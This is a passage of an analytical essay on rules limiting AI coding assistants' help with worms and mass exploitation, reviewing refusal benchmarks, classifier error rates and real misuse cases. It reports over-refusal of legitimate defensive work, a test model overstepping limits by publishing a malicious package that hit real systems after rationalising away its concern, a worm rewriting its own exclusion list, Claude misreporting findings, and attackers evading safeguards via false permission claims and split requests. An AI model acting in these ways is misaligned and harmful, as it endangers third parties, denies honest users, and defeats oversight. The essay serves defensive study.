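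The two approaches also disagree about practice networks. A worm for a sealed laboratory seems to belong in the green zone, but the same code could spread elsewhere if someone copied it out of the lab. Examining the target works best when an agent is about to run something, because an assistant that writes a program for later use may have no target to examine.

Jones and colleagues tested eight models on 20 web-hacking tasks, five times each, for a total of 800 runs. They made flawed pages look like part of real websites in the red zone. The agent examined the site and then refused, as they wanted, in only 18 runs. GPT-5.2 refused in 62 per cent of its runs, but only 13 of those refusals came after it had examined the site. Six of the eight models refused in at most 5 per cent of their runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task in an easier set that used crude dummy pages, but none of the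 realistic ones.

These results are a serious warning about break-ins at single organisations. They are much less informative about the proposed line, because each task concerned one website and none involved a worm. Another nine tasks asked only for a plan to assess a real site, with no exploitation. Most models never refused these, which troubled Jones and colleagues, but the proposed line would allow such plans. The tests covered only web vulnerabilities, and the models are older than Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which have stricter safeguards.

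### Honest users and claims of permission

Jones and colleagues describe a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asked an agent to test the site's login system. The agent refused because it couldn't confirm that Wikipedia had approved the test. Refusing was right if the user was lying, but an agent that always refused without such confirmation would be useless to professional security testers. Asking for documents would not help much because they are easy to forge.

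A claim of permission can count against an honest user. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how three models responded to 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend computer networks against professional attackers. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2 per cent. They refused 21.8 per cent of the requests that mentioned authorisation or a similar defensive context, and 11.6 per cent of the others. When the researchers removed the mentions of authorisation or defensive context, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent. The models may have learned to associate such statements with attempts to trick them.

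This finding rests on fairly few cases, since the published rates imply that only about 135 requests contained a statement of authorisation. The highest rate in the study, 50 per cent, was for requests that combined such a statement with words like "exploit" or "payload", and it appears to rest on about ten requests.

Campbell and colleagues also found that the models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing such words and 11.2 per cent of the rest. The rates imply that about 120 requests contained them, which would account for only about 37 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had another cause. In the researchers' tests, suspicious words and statements of authorisation also predicted refusals poorly, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83.

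Some of the most useful work had the highest refusal rates:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Very little of this work should involve writing a worm or breaking into strangers' machines, so models that refused only what the proposed line prohibits would probably have refused few or none of these requests. The figures may overstate the problem, because Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by matching text patterns and counted vague or deflecting answers as refusals. The results are also a poor guide to any particular assistant today, because the models date from 2024 and their refusal rates ranged from 6.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

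A developer can reduce the problem by choosing rules that seldom depend on permission. In the table of five requests, permission doesn't change the verdict on the inventory scan, the vulnerability check, the tool that finds its own targets or the package. It could matter for the spreading test, and it does matter for a harness that runs on a client's list.

### Mistakes by classifiers

The developer needs software to apply even a clear rule to an enormous number of requests. For GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, OpenAI used a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier flagged anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model then assigned it to one of OpenAI's risk categories, if any applied.

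OpenAI tested the slower model on deliberately hard cases. Some had fooled an earlier version, and others were close to the boundary between low-risk and high-risk work. The model flagged 77.8 per cent of the user prompts that were harmful or high-risk dual use (its *recall*), and 37.1 per cent of the prompts it flagged were actually in one of those categories (its *precision*). On the assistant's replies, recall was 88.8 per cent and precision was 24.1 per cent.

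Precision depends on the share of bad prompts in the test, which OpenAI doesn't give. If one prompt in five was bad, the monitor must have flagged about a third of the acceptable ones. The monitor should raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary requests, because most have nothing to do with cybersecurity. OpenAI also deliberately accepted lower precision to catch more bad requests. It gave no separate results for worms or mass scanning, so these figures don't show how well a monitor could apply the proposed line.

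Experts hired to look for gaps in the monitor spent 2,151 hours and submitted 279 reports of material they thought it should have blocked. OpenAI confirmed 132 of them, counting a report only if expert reviewers agreed with it. Some of the others may have failed for technical reasons, but OpenAI acknowledges that experts can disagree about borderline cases. A rule that depends on a few facts in the code should leave less room for such disagreement.

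### Why rare requests cause many false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier can block far more honest users than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 ask for prohibited code, and the classifier blocks 90 of those 100. The number of honest users it blocks depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of good requests that it wrongly flags.

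| False-alarm rate | Good requests blocked | Bad requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The last column is the classifier's precision. If *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

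When bad requests are very rare, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so precision reaches one half only when *f* falls to about *rb*. In this example, that means a false-alarm rate of 0.009 per cent, or one in about 11,000 good requests. Raising recall from 90 to 100 per cent would catch ten more bad requests but barely change the other columns.

The average false-alarm rate also understates the burden on people doing security work. They face nearly all the false alarms, because a classifier is unlikely to flag a request for a holiday website as a worm. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests concern security. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent across all requests would then block about half of the legitimate security work, while a rate of 0.01 per cent would block one request in 200.

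A narrow rule makes it easier to keep false positives low, because many honest requests look related to hacking but few resemble a program that finds new machines and starts copies of itself on them. The main exceptions are administrators' deployment scripts and worm samples that defenders want to understand. A classifier therefore has to tell whether the assistant is analysing a worm or helping to build one. Telling legitimate exploitation harnesses from criminal ones is much harder.

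A developer can also respond to an alarm by sending the request to a weaker model or asking for proof of identity, as OpenAI did, instead of refusing. Either response does less harm to an honest user than a ban. But false alarms cause problems even when nobody loses access. OpenAI warns that they give its reviewers more to read and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

### What the test sets measure

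Developers and researchers use sets of malicious prompts to measure how often models refuse. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public sets. Two of them, RMCBench and MOCHA, have a separate category for worms, and a third, MalwareBench, has a broader category called "download-and-propagation". The review doesn't describe a category for mass exploitation in any of the sets. One set, CyberSecEval 3, tests whether a model helps human attackers work on a larger scale, but the review leaves that part out because it doesn't ask for malicious code.

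The refusal rates reported for these sets combine many kinds of malware, so they don't show how often models refuse to write a worm. The overall rates also aren't fairly comparable across sets, because the sets define malware differently and their prompts request it in different ways. None of the papers reports a standard measure of how well independent annotators agreed on what counted as a refusal.

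In RMCBench, eleven models refused about 40 per cent of requests to write malicious code from a description, but only about 12 per cent of requests that supplied existing code to work on. If the same pattern holds for worms, models are less likely to refuse requests to modify an existing worm, the kind of help that enlarged Mirai, than requests to write a new one. A test of the self-propagation clause should therefore include both kinds of request.

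Young and Moody also mention their own unpublished study, in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for information about harmful topics but complied more often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, when asked for the corresponding code. The proposed line requires the opposite, since it would let an assistant explain how a worm spreads but not write one. This is weak evidence until the study appears in full, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume a model that refuses to give harmful information will also refuse to write harmful code.

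Young and Moody found attacks through software packages in only two of the thirteen sets, one of which contributes about 60 prompts. Requests for a self-republishing package are therefore among the least tested of the five, although worms of this kind caused some of the largest outbreaks of 2026.

### Requests split into parts

A user can evade a bright line by splitting a prohibited program into innocent-looking requests. This can also defeat the five-factor framework, which rates each request separately. Linder and colleagues call such ratings "necessary but not sufficient" and want developers to also look for patterns across requests. OpenAI lists request splitting among the remaining risks for GPT-5.3-Codex and calls it under-studied.

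MOCHA is the only one of the thirteen sets that tests split requests, with 3,601 conversations that divide a harmful job into several harmless-looking steps. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's refusal rate was 54.1 percentage points lower in these conversations than for single requests. That was the largest drop among twenty models, all of them now old, so it is a worst case rather than a typical result.

Splitting the work across separate conversations weakens the proposed line's mass-exploitation clause more than its self-propagation clause. Someone who has obtained an exploit and a list of targets this way can easily join them without help. The parts of a worm are harder to combine, because the result has to run unattended on machines its author has never seen. A person who lacks the skill to do this must eventually ask for help with the assembled program, where the self-copying is visible in the code.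 The assistant can then refuse, even if it wrote some of the parts earlier without recognising their purpose.

A developer can improve the odds of recognizing such code by examining whole conversations and keeping a record for each account, as OpenAI does. These records help most with a persistent user of one service, because they don't include anything the user has asked another company's assistant.

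## Does the line still work when AI agents act and open models are available?

An attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking requests has to work out the pieces and join the results. An AI agent can do both, and it can also remove the need for a harness, the program that works through a list of targets. Suppose someone tells an agent to break into one company's server, then starts 500 more sessions and names a different company in each. Each session attacks a single organisation and contains no harness, so an assistant that checks each session separately would find nothing that the mass-exploitation clause prohibits.

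This attack may take only a few minutes of supervision per target instead of days of skilled work, which would let one person reach many victims. It still doesn't scale by Herley's definition, because attacking 500 targets takes roughly 500 times as much computing and operator attention as attacking one.

### Thirty targets and a few minutes each

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack several at once. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

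The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators falsely claimed to be testing their clients' defences. Anthropic's systems eventually detected the campaign because the activity was so sustained.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes approving an exploit after Claude had worked for 1 to 4 hours. In another, a person spent 5 to 20 minutes approving which stolen data to keep after Claude had searched a database for 2 to 6 hours. If each victim required only those two approvals, one operator could supervise between 16 and 68 victims in an eight-hour day. The real number would be lower, because the operators also had to check Claude's claims. Claude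 sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that the 80-90% estimate met with scepticism. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which outsiders can't check. The AI mostly gave the group extra labour, and its large share of the work doesn't mean it had a large effect. Most of the attacks apparently failed, and the group relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools.

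### More victims or better attacks?

AI also saved labour in a campaign that Amazon's security staff investigated in early 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. These devices are firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. The attacker found devices with login pages open to the internet and tried common passwords. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker used a flaw in the devices.

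He used AI models from at least two companies to write tools and plan attacks. AWS rates his own skill as low to medium. He couldn't fix exploits that failed, and he moved on when a network was well protected.

He compromised 600 devices in 39 days, or about 15 a day, far fewer than Mirai, which at first averaged more than 3,000 an hour without any AI. But Mirai's operators mostly wanted devices that could send traffic. This attacker went on into the networks behind some of the firewalls and stole complete password databases, using a collection of tools that would normally suggest a well-funded team. The proposed line could have hindered him, because his tools included bulk-scanning scripts, but only if the mass-exploitation clause covered attacks that use passwords as well as those that use exploits.

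On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a case that was more about skill. Criminals planning a mass-exploitation campaign had a zero-day exploit for a popular system administration tool. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini.

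Google's evidence is the exploit's code, which had a textbook style and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google told the software's developer about the flaw and may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with the exploit. Under the proposed line, an assistant could have written this exploit, because the request need not have mentioned how many systems the criminals meant to attack.

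Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) gives its release date as 10 September. Five of the cases bear on scale:

| Attackers | Reach | What AI did | How they chose victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | In one operation, data from about 200 customers of a software provider | Nearly all the work in that operation | Largely by which stolen passwords and keys worked |
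| Chinese-speaking spies, two of them students | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for flaws continuously, with over a dozen possible zero-days in a month | By sector, and by scanning for weak points |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Helped adapt one successful attack to each company | By industry |
| A French-speaking hacktivist working alone | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered | Helped write exploits and build a search engine for stolen records | By political affiliation |
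| Spies linked to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations targeted | Rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it | By intelligence value |

Anthropic concludes that AI mainly reduced the effort needed for familiar attacks. The possible zero-days suggest that some attackers also gained skill. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and it can't know what the same people would have managed without Claude.

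The attack on the AI companies resembles the hypothetical attack with 500 sessions. An ordinary harness repeats the same steps on every target and fails when a target differs, but this attacker could adjust his method for each company.

These cases also weaken an assumption behind the mass-exploitation clause. Herley expected attackers working at scale to target whoever was vulnerable, because a person had to research each victim. Agents can do much of that research, so an attacker can now pick fifty victims for who they are, and the clause would not cover that campaign.

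### From code to conduct

If the scale of an attack is visible only across many sessions, a rule about scale has to apply to their total. An AI developer could count how many different owners' systems each account attacks. That count alone would not distinguish a security-testing firm with forty clients from a criminal with forty victims, but the developer could ask the firm for a client list through a verified-access programme.

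Criminals can also keep each account's count low. The French-speaking hacktivist ran his campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and his requests blended in with the owners' own. The FortiGate attacker split his work between two AI companies, so neither would have seen all of it.

Developers can respond by grouping sessions that share targets, tools or internet addresses, and by exchanging information with each other. After GTG-1002, Anthropic said it was building systems to detect autonomous attacks early. But grouping sessions produces a suspicion rather than a plain fact, so a rule that depends on it is no longer a bright line in the sense used here. Grouping also takes time, and the first victims may already have lost their data by then.

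A simpler fix is to prohibit unauthorised break-ins to even one system, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. An attacker then gains nothing by starting 500 sessions. The hard part is detecting false claims of permission, which GTG-1002 used to get Claude's help.

The number of targets can be evidence that a user is lying about having permission. A claim to be testing a client's network is plausible once, but much less so when the user makes it about thirty unrelated companies and government agencies in several countries, especially if no testing firm has registered the account. Using the count this way doesn't require the developer to decide how many victims are too many.

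The self-propagation clause needs less revision. An agent that starts helper agents under the user's account isn't self-propagating, because the copies run on computers the user pays for. It self-propagates when it installs itself on somebody else's machine and the new copy looks for further machines. An assistant or a monitor can observe that step within one session, without counting anything.

### A malicious package that nobody asked for

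Every attacker discussed so far wanted to break into real organisations. In 2026 an Anthropic model broke into real organisations during a test, although nobody had asked it to attack a real target.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the model did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python code, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it.

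The package ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent back that company's passwords and keys, which the model then used to get further into the company's systems.

Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. When strangers' machines began installing the package, the model mistook them for part of the exercise.

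Neither clause of the proposed line fits this incident well. The package didn't copy itself, and the model was targeting one company, which didn't exist. The package's reach came from the public registry, as Shai-Hulud's came from npm. A better rule for this case would forbid an agent from putting malicious code where strangers' computers will run it, whatever the agent believes about its environment. The model had made the right judgement and then reasoned its way out of it. Under a rule with no exception for simulations, that reasoning would have been irrelevant.

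Such a rule would make models hard to test if they refused to attack simulated systems, which developers need them to do to measure their capabilities. Developers therefore also need barriers outside the model, such as a network that really is disconnected. Anthropic had turned off its usual classifiers and monitoring for the test. It says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what the model did.

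In another incident, a different test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model got into real systems. It grouped these six runs into three incidents. A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

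Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure to train its models well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still attributes them partly to operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. The newer explanation fits the package incident better, since the model identified the danger and then explained it away.

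### A worm that runs on an open model

Developers can stop some of this conduct when their models run on computers they control. They lose that control with an *open-weight model*, because they publish the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone can then run or alter it.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested a worm driven by an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor. The worm examined each machine it found and generated an attack for it, whereas older worms such as WannaCry carried a fixed set of exploits.

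The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines (70 per cent of the network) and started a copy of itself on 20.4. The paper gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8 per cent, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified, not by the 33 machines.

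When the researchers supplied published information about flaws that became public after its model's training ended, the worm exploited those too. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws. A worm like this could therefore keep exploiting new flaws after owners patched the ones it started with.

However, it spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Guan and colleagues report that it spread at a roughly constant rate at first, then slowed when most of the remaining machines were difficult ones. Over the week it averaged about three new machines a day. The accelerating growth that made Code Red so hard to stop did not appear, though a network of 33 machines may be too small to show it.

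The conditions favoured the worm because every machine had at least one flaw and could reach all the others, and none ran security software. Even so, only 44 per cent of attempts to exploit a machine worked. Most of the rest failed because the model wrote faulty code. Copies of the worm kept retrying the difficult machines until one succeeded.

In the main experiment, the model ran on the researchers' own processors, not on the infected machines. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts to set up its model on a machine it had taken over. The researchers' claim that each new infection costs the attacker nothing depends on this step, because the worm then runs on stolen computing power. If the claim holds outside the laboratory, agents would meet Herley's definition of a scalable attack after all.

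Earlier evaluations suggested that such models were less capable. In one that Guan and colleagues cite, none of 17 models completed a whole attack against state-of-the-art defences. Guan and colleagues argue that the earlier tests gave the models too little supporting software. Both findings could be right, since the Toronto network had no defences to get past. The Toronto study is good evidence that a small open model can drive a worm through neglected machines, but it doesn't test the worm on a monitored network.

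A legitimate worm's built-in limits can fail if the worm can change its own code. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* reports that the Toronto worm found, in its own code, the list of addresses it was not allowed to attack, and rewrote the list without being told to. EternalGlue's approved list was safe unless a person edited it. A worm that can change its own code needs limits it can't reach, and the researchers enforced theirs from outside the machines the worm ran on.

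The team made much the same choice about publication as the MIT programmers in 1988. It described what the worm did but withheld the code, the model's name and many details of how the worm worked. It informed the Canadian government before publishing and left out features that would have hidden the worm from defenders. It plans to release the test network openly and is setting up a process with the university for vetted researchers to request the worm.

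### Are refusals pointless if open models suffice?

Guan and colleagues call the safety controls of commercial AI companies "structurally irrelevant" to their worm. If attackers can run a capable model on their own computers and remove any refusals, a refusal by Claude or GPT seems to inconvenience only honest users.

The claim is true of a worm that is already spreading, since no company can switch off its model. It is less convincing about how someone would get such a worm. Researchers, not the model, wrote the Toronto worm, and they credit much of its success to the software they built around the model. Someone without their skills would need help to build that software, and a better assistant would be more helpful.

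A surveillance case in Anthropic's September report shows how an attacker might combine hosted and local models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models. It kept working after Anthropic banned his account, according to The Next Web. A refusal could have been effective only while he was still building the system.

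Criminals also go to a lot of trouble to use commercial models. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes organised schemes for getting anonymous access to the premium versions. Anthropic points out that a thief can also resell stolen keys, run his attacks at someone else's expense, and make the activity look like the owner's, so these schemes don't prove that open models aren't good enough for criminals. The man who attacked thirty AI companies is better evidence of a gap in ability, because he tried more than a dozen ways, all unsuccessful, to get access to an unreleased Claude model.

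The size of the gap depends on the task. It may hardly matter any more for attacks on undefended machines with known flaws, since the Toronto worm used a model published in 2025. But that study gives no evidence that such a model could build an attack on a well-protected browser, as GPT-6 Astra did in about 41 hours.

Even a temporary gap can protect people, because owners keep patching while an attacker waits. If owners have patched half of the vulnerable machines after 43 days and continue at the same proportional rate, a week's delay would leave an attacker with 11 per cent fewer targets, and a 90-day delay would leave him with 77 per cent fewer. These figures are optimistic, since many owners never patch. Delay would not protect firewalls with weak passwords, because the passwords stay weak until someone changes them.

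The objection is really about the size of *H*, the extra harm that a reply lets a malicious user do. Let *s* be the share of that harm he could do anyway with an open model. Refusing is then the better policy when

pH(1 − s) > (1 − p)B

Suppose *H* is 10,000 times *B*, the benefit to each honest asker. If one asker in 1,000 is malicious (*p* = 0.001), refusing remains better until open models supply about 90 per cent of the harm. If one in 100 is malicious (*p* = 0.01), the threshold rises to about 99 per cent.

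Few honest people need a new worm, so *p* is probably higher for worms than for most security requests. Refusing to write one can therefore be worthwhile even when open models are nearly as good. Ordinary exploits and scanning tools have many more honest users, so refusing to write those could do more harm than good when open models are that close.

Publishing a complete worm like the Toronto one could end the advantage much faster than better models would, because attackers would no longer need an assistant to build one, just as Mirai's imitators didn't need to write their own scanner. Anthropic found that several attackers were already using free frameworks for running groups of hacking agents. Those frameworks automate break-ins, but an attacker who wants a worm still has to make the agents copy themselves reliably to many kinds of machines. The Toronto team found this hard enough that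 it wrote special tools to do it, which it has kept private.
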